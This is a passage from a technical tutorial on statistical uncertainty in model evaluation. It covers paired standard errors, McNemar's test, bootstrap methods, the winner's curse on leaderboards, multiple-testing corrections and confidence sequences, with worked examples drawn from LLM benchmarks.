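The Brier score of a record cannot exceed 1, so heavy tails are not a problem. Log loss has no upper limit. If an event happens after the model gave it a probability of one in a million, that record's log loss is 13.8, and if the model gave it a probability of zero, the average is infinite. Teams usually clip predictions to a range such as 0.0001 to 0.9999, and the limits should be the same for every model because they change the score.

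Neither measure isolates calibration. If $q$ is the true frequency of the event at a given prediction $p$, the expected Brier score splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{E}[(p-y)^2]=\mathrm{E}[(p-q)^2]+\mathrm{E}[q(1-q)]$$

The Brier score is the sum of the squared calibration error and a term that is lower for models that separate likely events from unlikely ones. Suppose half of all records have a 95% chance of an event and the other half 65%. A model that predicts 80% for all of them is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.16. A model that predicts 90% and 60% is 5 points too low on every record but scores 0.14. The second model is more useful for most purposes, but someone who needs correct probabilities would have to recalibrate it first. A confidence interval for either score would not reveal this miscalibration. The improvement in the Brier score after recalibration, measured on held-out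 records, estimates the squared calibration error. Berta and colleagues extend this idea to other measures.

The Brier score and log loss are truthful, meaning that reporting the true probabilities gives the best expected score. ECE is not truthful, which is a disadvantage when people optimise for the metric. In the ten-bin example, a forecaster who reports the true probabilities would have an ECE of about 3.2% on 1,000 records. Reporting the overall average for every record would put them all in one bin and lower the ECE to about 1%, but the predictions would be much less informative. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025) proves that a squared version of the binned error removes this incentive to misreport if the outcomes do not influence the choice of bins. The squared error is not sensitive to calibration alone, but *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025)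 constructs other measures that are, and that are also truthful.

The simple intervals for both scores hold when the evaluation data was not used in training. If researchers train and evaluate on the same small dataset, they have to correct the score for overfitting, and that correction is uncertain. *Bootstrap Confidence Limits for Bootstrap Overfitting-Corrected Model Performance* (2025) simulated 5,000 datasets of 200 records, each with a logistic regression on 15 predictors. Percentile intervals shifted by the estimated overfitting contained the true Brier score only 70% of the time, against a target of 95%. A method that also accounts for variation in the correction reached 95%. It did equally well for the calibration slope, which is below 1 when a model's predictions are too extreme. *Estimand-specific bootstrap confidence intervals after optimism correction for prediction models* (2026)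 found that, for calibration measures, two of its bootstrap methods came close to 95% when there were many events for each predictor, while the two-stage and location-shifted methods stayed well below.

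## Comparing two models on the same records

People usually run an evaluation to choose between models, so they need to know the difference between two scores. When both models have answered the same records, an analyst can often estimate that difference more precisely than either score, because a hard record tends to lower both scores.

Miller shows how bare differences mislead with invented scores for two fictional models, Galleon and Dreadnought, on three real tests:

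| Test | Questions | Galleon | Dreadnought | Difference (points) | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5,000 | 65.5% | 63.0% | +2.5 | +1.2 to +3.8 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 83.6% | 86.7% | −3.1 | −7.2 to +1.0 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 75.3% | 78.0% | −2.7 | −6.1 to +0.7 |

Only Galleon's lead on MATH has an interval that excludes zero. Dreadnought leads by wider margins on HumanEval and MGSM, but HumanEval is too small to resolve a gap of 3 points, and MGSM's 2,500 questions come from only 250 problems.

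### The paired standard error

Suppose models A and B answer the same 10,000 independent records. A gets 84.0% right and B gets 84.6%. The records fall into four groups:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 8,230 | 170 |
| **A wrong** | 230 | 1,370 |

Let $d_i$ be B's score on record $i$ minus A's score. It is 1 if only B is right, −1 if only A is right, and 0 if both get the same result. The average of the $d_i$ is the gap between the models, 0.6 points. Since this is an ordinary average of $n$ independent numbers, its standard error is

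$$\text{paired standard error}=\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(d)}{n}},\qquad \mathrm{Var}(d)=\mathrm{Var}(s_A)+\mathrm{Var}(s_B)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(s_A,s_B)$$

where $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the two models' scores on a record. The unpaired standard error, $\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_A^2+\mathrm{SE}_B^2}$, leaves out the covariance. That is correct when the models answer separate samples, because one of them might then have drawn easier records. It is too large when the models answer the same records and tend to fail on the same ones.

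For answers that are right or wrong, only the records on which the models disagree affect the gap. With $n_A$ records that only A gets right and $n_B$ that only B gets right,

$$\text{paired standard error}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{n_A+n_B-\frac{(n_B-n_A)^2}{n}}$$

In the example this is $\sqrt{400-0.36}/10{,}000$, or 0.20 points.

| Method | Standard error (points) | 95% interval for B minus A |
|---|---|---|
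| Unpaired | 0.51 | 0.6 ± 1.0 |
| Paired | 0.20 | 0.6 ± 0.4 |

Only the unpaired interval includes zero. An unpaired comparison would need about 66,000 records per model to be as precise as the paired one.

The gain depends on the correlation $\rho$ between the two models' scores. If the models are about equally accurate, pairing multiplies the variance by $1-\rho$. The correlation in the example is 0.85, which is high but plausible for two versions of one model. For a correlation of 0.5, Miller says that pairing cuts the variance by a third, from 1/6 to 1/9, but his formula halves it, to 1/12. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton, 2024) agrees with the formula, reporting that at this correlation the standard deviation of the difference is about 70% of its value for independent scores.

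The measured gain from pairing varies widely. *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) uses the same 100 questions to compare models before and after fine-tuning, and its paired standard errors are 18% to 91% of the unpaired ones. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* finds that, across 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard, an unpaired test would need a median of 2.15 times as many questions as a paired one, with a range from 1.33 to 5.39.

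Pairing does not remove the correlation between records from the same user or document, so the analyst applies the clustered standard error to the differences $d_i$. The design effect can be much larger for the difference than for either model's score. For example, if B beats A only on legal documents, the differences will cluster by subject even when overall accuracy barely does.

Readers can compute a paired standard error from published figures if they know the correlation:

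$$\text{paired standard error}=\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_A^2+\mathrm{SE}_B^2-2\rho\,\mathrm{SE}_A\,\mathrm{SE}_B}$$

Miller therefore asks people who publish scores for several models to add the pairwise differences, their standard errors and the correlations.

### McNemar's test

The psychologist Quinn McNemar published a test for paired yes-or-no results in 1947. It uses only the records on which the models disagree. If the two models are equally accurate, each disagreement is as likely to favour A as B, like a coin toss. With 400 disagreements, the number that favour B then has a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{400/4}=10$. The observed number is 230, which is three standard deviations above the mean. In general,

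$$z=\frac{n_B-n_A}{\sqrt{n_A+n_B}}$$

The example gives $60/20=3.0$. The p-value, which is the probability of a split at least this uneven if the models were equally accurate, is 0.003. Dividing the gap by its paired standard error also gives 3.0. The two methods differ only in the small term $(n_B-n_A)^2/n$, so they nearly always agree on large data.

*Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) reports that in 1998 Dietterich preferred McNemar's test to one that compares the two accuracies as separate proportions. The exact version of McNemar's test uses coin-toss probabilities instead of the normal approximation. The mid-p version does too, but counts only half the probability of the observed split. The normal approximation can include a continuity correction, which subtracts 1 from $|n_B-n_A|$ before $z$ is computed. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake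 (2013) conclude in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* that the mid-p and uncorrected versions are better than the exact one, which is too conservative.

The choice between versions of McNemar's test matters little when the models disagree on many records. In simulations with 500 questions, *Resolution Diagnostics* found false-positive rates within 1.1 percentage points of the intended 5% for every version. The mid-p and uncorrected versions detected a true difference 79% of the time, compared with 76% for the exact and corrected versions.

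With few disagreements, the versions of McNemar's test can lead to different conclusions. Suppose fine-tuning changes the result on five questions out of 100, and all five are improvements. The p-value is 0.025 without a correction, 0.03 with mid-p, 0.06 with the exact version and 0.07 with the continuity correction. Five changed answers are too few to settle whether fine-tuning helped, whichever version is used. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a Python library for comparing models, which uses the exact version when there are fewer than 25 disagreements.

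When a result is borderline, the uncorrected and exact versions of McNemar's test can give p-values on opposite sides of 0.05 even on larger benchmarks. Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B differ by 0.46 points on HellaSwag, which has 10,042 questions. *Resolution Diagnostics* reports a p-value of 0.049 from the uncorrected version and 0.054 from the exact one. These figures imply that exactly one of the models is right on roughly 550 questions. The interval for the gap runs from about 0 to 0.9 points, which is more informative than whether the p-value is below 0.05.

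### A bootstrap that gives both models the same weights

McNemar's test works only for scores of 0 or 1. For partial credit, AUC, F1 or calibration measures, the analyst can bootstrap the difference by repeatedly resampling the records, scoring both models on each sample and subtracting one score from the other. The spread of these differences gives the interval.

Each replicate must use the same resample for both models. In the accuracy example, a replicate needs only one Poisson draw for each of the four groups of records. If the draws are 8,300 for both right, 160 for only A right, 240 for only B right and 1,350 for both wrong, the replicate has 10,050 records and the difference in accuracy is $80/10{,}050$, or 0.80 points. Over many replicates, the standard deviation of the differences is 0.20 points. Resampling separately for each model would give 0.51 points, the unpaired figure.

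Hash-seeded weights are convenient when the two models' results are in different tables on many machines. Computing $d_i$ requires joining the tables record by record. Hash seeding gives each record or user the same weights in both tables, so the program can compute each model's replicates separately and subtract them at the end. The two jobs must use the same hash function and the same records. If model A timed out on some records, the analyst has to count them as failures or drop them for both models.

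A formula also works for metrics that have a per-record contribution, such as recall and F1, which use residuals, and AUC, which uses placements. The analyst divides each model's residuals or placement deviations by the same totals as before, subtracts A's contribution from B's for each record, and proceeds as for a single model. DeLong and colleagues developed their AUC method for comparisons like this.

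Wang shows algebraically why these methods agree. If A wins a share $q_A$ of the questions and B a share $q_B$, the variance of the difference on one question is $q_A+q_B-(q_A-q_B)^2$. Both the ordinary formula and the bootstrap give this value. The sign test, which is McNemar's test when scores are 0 or 1, assumes that A and B are equally likely to win and gives $q_A+q_B$, which is slightly larger.

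### Why overlapping intervals do not show that models are equal

In the example, the 95% interval for A runs from 83.3% to 84.7% and the interval for B from 83.9% to 85.3%. They overlap for most of their length, and B's score lies inside A's interval. Yet the difference is significant in the paired test ($z=3.0$).

Judging whether two models differ by whether their confidence intervals overlap can mislead in two ways. First, even with separate samples, overlapping intervals don't rule out a significant difference. If both models have the same standard error, their 95% intervals stop overlapping only when the gap exceeds $2\times1.96=3.92$ standard errors, but the interval for the difference excludes zero once the gap exceeds $1.96\sqrt2=2.77$. Gaps between these two values are significant although the intervals overlap. Second, the separate intervals don't account for the correlation between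 the two models' estimates. If it is 0.5, a gap above 1.96 standard errors is significant.

*A “Significant” Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution*, a guide for authors and reviewers, lists the overlap rule among common misreadings of confidence intervals. *XREPOTEST* (2026), which tests how well 14 models write unit tests, counts the top models as distinguishable if their 95% intervals do not overlap. Using non-overlap this way is safe, but it can miss real differences. The paper also runs McNemar's test on pairs of models.

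Longjohn and colleagues display 83.4% intervals instead. Each extends 1.39 standard errors either side of the score, so two intervals of equal width stop overlapping when the scores are 2.77 standard errors apart, which is the right threshold for independent scores. The researchers still consider intervals for the pairwise differences more appropriate. If the scores had a correlation of 0.5, the right level would be about 67%, and at 0.85 it would be about 41%.

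No set of per-model error bars can work for every pair, because the standard error of a gap depends on both models together. Suppose a leaderboard has two versions of one model, A1 and A2, and two versions of another, C1 and C2. The standard error of the gap is 0.2 points within a family and 0.4 between families. For one bar per model to work, the squares of any two models' bars would have to add up to the squared standard error of their gap. The four squares would then total $0.2^2+0.2^2=0.08$ when paired within families and $0.4^2+0.4^2=0.32$ when paired across families, which is impossible. A leaderboard needs a table of pairwise intervals, or at least an interval for the gap between each model and a common baseline.

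### The Llama 3 report

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) was an early example of a large technical report with 95% intervals on many of its scores. It uses the normal interval for a single model's accuracy. According to the report, these intervals understate the real variation, because the finite set of questions is not its only source.

"The Llama 3 Herd of Models" reports HumanEval scores of 58.5% ± 7.5 for the pre-trained Llama 3 70B and 45.1% ± 7.6 for Mixtral 8×22B. The two intervals, 51.0% to 66.0% and 37.5% to 52.7%, overlap. But even without pairing, the interval for the difference is 13.4 ± 10.7 points, which excludes zero.

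The report also prints the best score in each group in bold. On MBPP, another coding test, Llama 3 8B is in bold with 47.6% against 47.5% for Mistral 7B, although each score has an interval of ±4.4. Wang objects that the intervals in these tables are too wide for comparing models and add nothing new, because anyone can compute them from the score and the number of questions. A paired interval would have added new information. Meta released data from its evaluations, but for some rival models it had only published scores, which can't be paired.

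Chandrahas ran into that limit when reanalysing the report's scores for nine models on MMLU, a general-knowledge test with 14,042 questions. With unpaired tests and a correction for the number of comparisons, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant. One was Claude 3.5 Sonnet's lead of 0.8 points over GPT-4o. Before correction, that gap has a $z$ of about 2.2 in an unpaired test, and a paired test would give about 3.1 if the two models' scores on the questions had a correlation of 0.5. The p-values are approximate because the reanalysis treats each score as a share of all 14,042 questions, whereas Meta averaged the accuracies of the subjects.

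### Wang's all-pairs study

Wang, a researcher at Meta, measured how noisy such comparisons are in practice, using millions of graded answers from many models on many tests. The data include about 1,000 answers per question from each model on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and one per question on SWE-bench Verified. The study first appeared in December 2025, and the current version dates from October 2026.

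The all-pairs method takes every pair of models on a test and computes the paired variance of their difference. If there are several answers per question, it splits this variance into sampling noise and answer noise:

$$\mathrm{Var}(s_A-s_B)=\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(x_A-x_B)}_{\text{sampling noise}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{E}[\sigma_A^2]+\mathrm{E}[\sigma_B^2]}_{\text{answer noise}}$$

As before, $x$ is a model's average score on a question over unlimited attempts, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of its scores between attempts. Wang plots the results only for pairs whose gap is under five standard errors, since larger gaps are not in doubt.

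The estimate of the paired sampling variance needs a correction when there are few answers per question. Suppose two models each have a 50% chance of answering any question correctly, and each answers every question five times. Their true averages are the same on every question, so the paired sampling variance is zero. But their observed averages differ by chance, and the variance of that difference is $2\times0.25/5=0.1$ however many questions there are. The correction subtracts each model's answer variance, divided by its number of answers per question, from the variance of the observed differences. In Wang's check on MATH500 with five answers per question, the uncorrected estimate had a relative error of 70% even with 2,000 questions.

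Wang found that for most pairs of models with similar accuracy, the paired standard error of the difference is close to a single model's standard error ($\mathrm{SE}_{A-B}\approx\mathrm{SE}_A$). This allows a quick significance check without data on individual questions. If a model scores 80% on 1,000 questions, its standard error is 1.3 points, so another model would have to score about 2.5 points higher to be significantly better. The unpaired formula would require a lead of 3.5 points.

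A simple model explains the rule. Suppose both models have the same chance $u$ of getting a given question right, and $u$ varies between questions according to a Beta distribution with parameters $p$ and $1-p$, where $p$ is the overall accuracy. This distribution puts most questions near 0 or 1, so the models get them almost always right or almost always wrong. The two answers to a question are independent given $u$, so their difference has variance $2u(1-u)$. Averaging over the distribution gives

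$$\mathrm{E}[2u(1-u)]=p(1-p)$$

which is also the variance of one model's score on one question. Wang found that this distribution fits the measured success rates well. It implies a correlation of 0.5 between the models, and a correlation of 0.5 doubles the efficiency of a test. The median of 2.15 in *Resolution Diagnostics* is close to that.

The rule is a default for models from different developers, and it can be far off for closely related models. It implies that two models with 84% accuracy disagree on about 13% of questions, but the models in the worked example disagree on 4%, so their paired standard error is 0.20 points instead of the 0.37 the rule implies. The rule can also underestimate the noise. Wang reports that on multiple-choice tests such as MMLU, models that score little better than guessing have noise closer to that of independent scores. The data cover only tests with right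 and wrong answers, and Wang did not adjust for grouped questions, so a test like DROP needs a clustered paired standard error.

**Answer noise usually exceeds sampling noise.** At typical temperatures of 0.7 to 1, most of the paired variance came from models answering the same question differently on different attempts. Pairing cannot remove this variance, because the randomness in A's answer is independent of the randomness in B's, but averaging several answers per question can reduce it. Sampling noise is small in a paired comparison because largely the same questions are hard for current models, which Wang attributes to similar training data, architectures and methods.

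On HumanEval, pairing and averaging together reduce the smallest gap a comparison can detect from 11 points to between 2 and 4. The 11-point figure is about what the unpaired formula gives for 164 questions at 50% accuracy ($1.96\times5.5$). Pairing alone would reduce it to about 7.7 under Wang's rule, and averaging accounts for the rest of the reduction. An unpaired test with one answer per question would need between 1,200 and 5,000 questions to detect gaps as small.

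In Wang's second example, which follows a model's SWE-bench score during training, $z$ rises from 1.7 to 3.5 without any new questions. The p-value falls from 0.09 to 0.0005, so the evidence for a gain becomes much stronger.

### Why reruns and low temperatures are poor substitutes

Many teams use the spread of scores over several runs as an error bar, but that spread includes only answer noise. Suppose two models differ by 1 point on a 500-question test, and their true difference has a standard deviation of 0.3 across questions. A hundred reruns would measure the gap on those questions almost exactly. The standard error for the wider population of questions would still be at least $0.3/\sqrt{500}$, or 1.3 points, so another 500 questions could easily reverse the ranking. Wang criticises the paper that introduced Terminal-Bench for basing its confidence intervals on answer noise alone.

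The same reasoning applies to training curves. Researchers often judge noise by how much the score jumps between neighbouring checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved during training. Every checkpoint answers the same questions, so the jumps mostly reflect answer noise. Wang considers this method justified only if answer noise is known to be the larger part of the total noise.

The spread of a few run scores is also an inefficient estimate of answer noise. Wang simulated five runs of 100 questions, each with a 50% chance of a correct answer. One estimate used the variance of the five run scores, and the other used the variance of the five answers to each question, averaged over the questions. The first had about 500 times the variance of the second, because it reduces 500 answers to five numbers.

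In Miller's earlier example, lowering the temperature turned answer noise into sampling noise, which averaging repeated answers cannot reduce. Wang measured the same effect on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Total noise was about the same at temperatures 0.2 and 0.8, but most of it was sampling noise at 0.2 and answer noise at 0.8. In a paired comparison, a lower temperature can also exaggerate small differences. If model A has a 49% chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly at the ordinary temperature and model B has a 51% chance, the models are nearly identical, but at temperature 0 A always fails and B always succeeds.

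Lowering the temperature can also shift the score. Miller gives an example with true-or-false questions in which the chance of success is spread evenly between 1/3 and 1. At temperature 0, the model correctly answers every question whose chance of success was above one half, so average accuracy rises from 67% to 75%. The variance between questions rises about fivefold, from 1/27 to 3/16. Miller advises changing the temperature only to study the model at the new setting, which is a good reason if a product will run at that setting. For questions with one-word answers, evaluators can use the probability that the model assigns to the correct word as its score, which removes answer noise without changing the model's behaviour.

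### A real difference and one that matters

With enough data, the difference between almost any two models is statistically significant. If A and B disagreed on 4% of 10 million independent records, the paired interval would be only ±0.012 percentage points. A lead of 0.02 points would be significant but amount to two more correct answers per 10,000 records.

Wang describes a similar effect from repeated answers. Suppose A has a 60% chance and B a 61% chance of answering each of 100 true-or-false questions correctly. With one answer per question, the standard error of the gap is 7 points, too large to tell the models apart. With 400 answers per question, it falls to 0.35 points and $z$ is about 2.9. But if each model gave its most frequent answer to every question, both would score 100%, so the 1-point gap is real but may have no practical value.

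Analysts therefore need a second standard, which is the smallest difference that would change a decision. They should set it before seeing the results, based on costs such as the price of switching models. The table shows how to read an interval if that difference is 0.5 points.

| 95% interval for B minus A (points) | What the data support |
|---|---|
| 0.7 to 1.1 | B is better by enough to matter |
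| 0.2 to 1.0 | B is better, but perhaps not by enough |
| 0.01 to 0.03 | B is better by too little to matter |
| −0.2 to 0.3 | Any difference is too small to matter |
| −0.4 to 1.6 | The data cannot settle the question |

The last two intervals both include zero, so neither difference is statistically significant. However, only the narrower interval shows that the models are practically equivalent.

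The average score may also be the wrong thing to compare. In another of Wang's examples, A has a 10% chance of solving each question, while B always solves half of them and never solves the rest, so B's average is 50%. If a program can check the answers, as it can for formal proofs, A will eventually solve every question with repeated attempts, while B will never solve more than half.

A real difference between two models may not come from the change the developers made. Wang compared models that differed only in their random training seed. On one question-answering test, more of these pairs differed significantly than chance would produce, while on HellaSwag fewer did. Comparing two training methods therefore requires several training runs of each.

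## Many models, many slices and repeated checks

A test that wrongly finds a difference 5% of the time is good enough for a team that runs it once. But teams often compare dozens of models, score hundreds of slices and check a live metric every day. Each extra result increases the chance that noise alone will produce a striking one, which people are then likely to act on.

### Why the best score is too high

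Suppose ten models all have a true accuracy of 80%, and a team scores each on its own sample of 1,000 independent records. The standard error of each score is 1.26 points. The highest of ten independent normal draws lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner scores about 80 + 1.54 × 1.26 = 81.9%, which is 1.9 points above its true accuracy by luck alone.

Statisticians call this the winner's curse, and the usual 95% interval does not account for it. The winner's interval contains the true value of 80% only if none of the ten scores is more than 1.96 standard errors too high. The probability of that is $0.975^{10}$, or 78%. With 100 models, the probability is 8%.

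A shared test set reduces the problem, because luck that affects every model alike does not change which one wins. If the scores of every pair of models have correlation $\rho$, the winner's average excess is

$$e_k\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)(1-\rho)}{n}}$$

where $e_k$ is the average highest value among $k$ standard normal draws. The table gives the excess in percentage points for equally good models with 80% accuracy and 1,000 records.

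| Models | $e_k$ | Separate samples | Same records, $\rho=0.5$ | Same records, $\rho=0.85$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.2 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 4.1 | 2.9 | 1.6 |

If one model is truly far ahead, it wins on almost any sample and its score has little bias.

The cleanest remedy is to choose the best model on one sample and score it again on new records not used in the choice. The ordinary interval is then valid. Without new data, the team can choose on one half of the records and score on the other, but the interval becomes about 1.4 times as wide. If the new score is disappointing, scoring the runner-up on the same new records and keeping the better of the two brings the bias back.

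*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates the excess on public leaderboards, where fresh tasks are usually unavailable. Its bootstrap draws fewer tasks than the benchmark contains (268 out of 500 for SWE-bench Verified), ranks the models on each resample, and subtracts the winner's full-benchmark score from its resample score. The average difference, multiplied by $\sqrt{268/500}$, estimates the excess. An ordinary full-size bootstrap is unreliable here because the winner can change when models are nearly tied.

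The method was tested by splitting each of 14 benchmarks in half 200 times. The winning model's score on one half differed from its score on the other by an average of 2.38 points, and the correction reduced this difference to 0.73 points. On SWE-bench Verified, which had 173 entries, the correction lowered the scores of the two tied leaders from 79.2% to 78.3%. The top score there rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than the correction. The largest correction, 3.86 points, was for a set of 50 tasks with 81 models. The method corrects only for the luck of which tasks are in the benchmark, not for noise in the models' answers or for developers tuning their models to the benchmark.

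### Two hundred slices

Suppose a team compares a new model with the old one in 200 slices, and there is no true difference in performance in any slice. Testing each slice at the 5% level produces 200 × 0.05 = 10 false alarms on average. Overlap between slices does not change that average, but it makes the number of false alarms more variable.

Corrections for multiple testing limit one of two error rates. The family-wise error rate is the chance of at least one false alarm. The false discovery rate is the average share of false alarms among the slices that the procedure flags. Holm's procedure keeps the family-wise error rate at or below 5%:

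1. Sort the $K$ p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with $0.05/K$, the next with $0.05/(K-1)$, the next with $0.05/(K-2)$, and so on.
3. Stop at the first p-value above its limit, and flag only the slices before it.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published in 1995, keeps the false discovery rate at or below 5%:

1. Sort the p-values in the same way.
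2. Compare the $k$-th smallest with $0.05k/K$.
3. Find the largest $k$ whose p-value is within its limit, and flag that slice and every slice with a smaller p-value.

Here are both procedures on ten slices:

| $k$ | p-value | Holm limit | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg limit | Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0050 | Flag | 0.005 | Flag |
| 2 | 0.0053 | 0.0056 | Flag | 0.010 | Flag |
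| 3 | 0.012 | 0.0063 | Stop | 0.015 | Flag |
| 4 | 0.019 | | | 0.020 | Flag |
| 5 | 0.028 | | | 0.025 | Flag |
| 6 | 0.029 | | | 0.030 | Flag |
| 7 | 0.041 | | | 0.035 | |
| 8 | 0.32 | | | 0.040 | |
| 9 | 0.55 | | | 0.045 | |
| 10 | 0.81 | | | 0.050 | |

Without a correction, seven slices would count as significant. Holm flags two and Benjamini-Hochberg flags six. Benjamini-Hochberg includes the slice with the fifth-smallest p-value, even though that p-value is above its own limit, because the sixth-smallest is within its limit.

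Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) note in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* that Holm's guarantee holds however the p-values depend on each other. The Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee requires independent p-values or a form of positive dependence. If neither holds, the analyst can divide the 0.05 by $1+1/2+\dots+1/K$, which is about 5.9 for 200 slices.

**Release gates.** Holm suits a gate that blocks a release if any slice has got significantly worse, because one false alarm is enough to block it. With Holm, the gate stops a harmless model at most 5% of the time. But with 200 slices, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.00025, which requires a difference of 3.66 standard errors instead of 1.96. In a slice where the difference has a standard error of 1.26 points, a drop must reach 4.6 points to trigger the gate, compared with 2.5 without a correction. Restricting the gate to ten important slices,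 chosen in advance, lowers the threshold to 3.6 points.

A stricter gate releases the model only if the 95% interval for every slice rules out a drop of, say, 2 points. It needs no correction for multiple comparisons, because a harmful model is released only if the interval for a slice it harms wrongly rules out such a drop. However, the gate will also block many harmless models, because small slices have wide intervals.

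Benjamini-Hochberg suits an exploratory search for slices worth investigating. If it flags 40 slices, about two of them may be false alarms, which is acceptable in exchange for finding more real problems. The estimated drops in flagged slices are too large on average, for the same reason that a winner's score is too high, so the team should measure them again on new records before deciding how serious they are.

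### Checking a live metric repeatedly

A team that tests a live metric every day and stops at the first significant result also gives noise many chances. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* reports the chance of at least one false alarm when researchers test accumulating data at the 5% level at equally spaced points:

| Looks | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
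| Chance of a false alarm | 5% | 8% | 14% | 19% | 25% | 37% | 53% |

Five independent tests would give a 23% chance of at least one false positive. Five looks give a lower chance because each look reuses the data from earlier ones, but the chance approaches 100% as the number of looks grows.

If the team fixes the number of looks in advance, it can use a lower threshold at each. Lakens, in *Sequential Analysis*, gives 2.21% for three looks. The James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* reports his finding that 1.07% keeps the overall rate at 5% for ten looks. These thresholds correspond to 2.29 and 2.55 standard errors, so the intervals are only 17% and 30% wider than the usual 95% intervals.

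A dashboard that anyone can open at any time has no fixed number of looks. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) argues that a ban on peeking is unenforceable and that statisticians should instead provide methods that allow for it. Confidence sequences do this. If $C_n$ is the interval after $n$ records and $\theta$ is the true value, the two guarantees are

$$\text{ordinary interval: for each } n,\ P(\theta\in C_n)\ge 0.95$$

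$$\text{confidence sequence: } P(\theta\in C_n \text{ for every } n)\ge 0.95$$

With an ordinary interval, 95% of teams are right at any one moment, but far fewer are right at every moment. With a confidence sequence, 95% of teams never see an interval that excludes the truth, so they can stop whenever they like. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, construct versions that are valid for finite samples, and Johari and Pekelis (2015), in *Always Valid Inference*, develop the same idea for online experiments. *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) extends it to large-sample estimates like those in the earlier sections. A common large-sample formula is

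$$\text{score}\pm s_n\sqrt{\left(1+\frac{n_0}{n}\right)\left(\ln\left(1+\frac{n}{n_0}\right)+2\ln 20\right)}$$

where $s_n$ is the ordinary standard error after $n$ records and 20 is $1/0.05$. The analyst chooses the constant $n_0$ before seeing the data. The sequence is narrowest relative to an ordinary interval at about $n=8n_0$, so a team that expects to decide after 100,000 records would set $n_0$ to 12,500. For a model with 90% accuracy on independent records, this gives:

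| Records | Ordinary 95% interval (points) | Confidence sequence (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | ±0.59 | ±1.15 | 1.96 |
| 100,000 | ±0.19 | ±0.29 | 1.55 |
| 1,000,000 | ±0.059 | ±0.097 | 1.65 |
| 10,000,000 | ±0.019 | ±0.034 | 1.82 |

Even at its best, the sequence needs about 2.4 times as many records as an ordinary interval of the same width. A service with millions of records a day can easily supply the extra records, but they are a large expense for a team that pays people to label each one.

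*Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) tests an anytime-valid method on 1,000 simulated surveys with no true effect. Checking ordinary p-values after every 10 respondents, from 100 to 2,500, severely inflated the false-positive rate, but the anytime-valid method kept it below 5%.

The sequence should still use the number of independent units as $n$, which means counting users if records are grouped by user. Because the sequence estimates the average since the start, it reacts slowly to change. If accuracy drops from 90% to 85% after a million records, the running average is still 89.5% after another 100,000. To detect a sudden fault, a team should compare the model with a control running at the same time, or start a new sequence after each release.

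### Intervals for averages over tasks

Leaderboards often average a model's accuracy over several tasks. If the questions in different tasks are independent and task $j$ has standard error $\mathrm{SE}_j$, the average over $J$ tasks has standard error

$$\frac{1}{J}\sqrt{\sum_j \mathrm{SE}_j^2}$$

A small task can dominate this sum. In an example from Longjohn and colleagues, two models, A and B, answer three tasks with 200, 10,000 and 20,000 questions. Both get half the questions right on the two large tasks, but on the small one A gets 100 right and B gets 115. B's average is 2.5 points higher, and the bootstrap interval for its lead runs from −1.0 to 5.9 points. The 200 questions contribute about 97% of the variance, so adding questions to the other two tasks would barely narrow the interval.

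Their alternative is a Bayesian model that combines each task's results with prior information. It gives B a lead of 0.3 to 2.1 points and correctly identifies B as better. But the prior assumed that B would get 52.5% of questions right and A 50%, with a weight equivalent to 4,000 questions per task. The conclusion therefore comes largely from the prior. Using the same prior for both models would test the method more fairly.

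To bootstrap the average, the analyst resamples the questions within each task, recomputes each task's accuracy and averages the accuracies. Longjohn and colleagues applied this to 16 models on VTAB, a set of 19 image tasks. They didn't have the models' answers to individual questions, so they simulated them from the published accuracies. The top two models averaged 68.0% and 67.6%, and the interval for the difference, corrected for three comparisons, was −0.1 to 0.8 points.

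The method of averaging affected the rankings more than noise did. Rescaling each task's scores to a common range swapped the top two models. The models in third and sixth place by average accuracy had about the same average rank across tasks. A confidence interval does not reflect the choice of averaging method, so the team should make this choice before seeing the results.

### Intervals for ranks

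The same bootstrap can produce intervals for ranks. The analyst ranks the models in each replicate and takes percentiles of each model's rank. On VTAB, this gave both leading models an interval from first to second place.

Ties make this method unreliable. If five models are equally good, each one's true rank is the whole range from first to fifth, and an interval should contain all of it. But the sample puts the five in some order by luck, and the resamples tend to preserve that order. In simulations by Neuhof and Benjamini, bootstrap rank intervals had an average coverage of 98% without ties and 66% with them. Their own method kept 98% in the presence of ties. For each model, it works as follows:

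1. Test the paired difference between this model and every other one, in both directions.
2. Apply Holm's procedure to the tests of whether each other model is better, at the 2.5% level. The best plausible rank is one plus the number of significantly better models.
3. Do the same for the tests of whether each other model is worse. The worst plausible rank is the total number of models minus the number of significantly worse ones.

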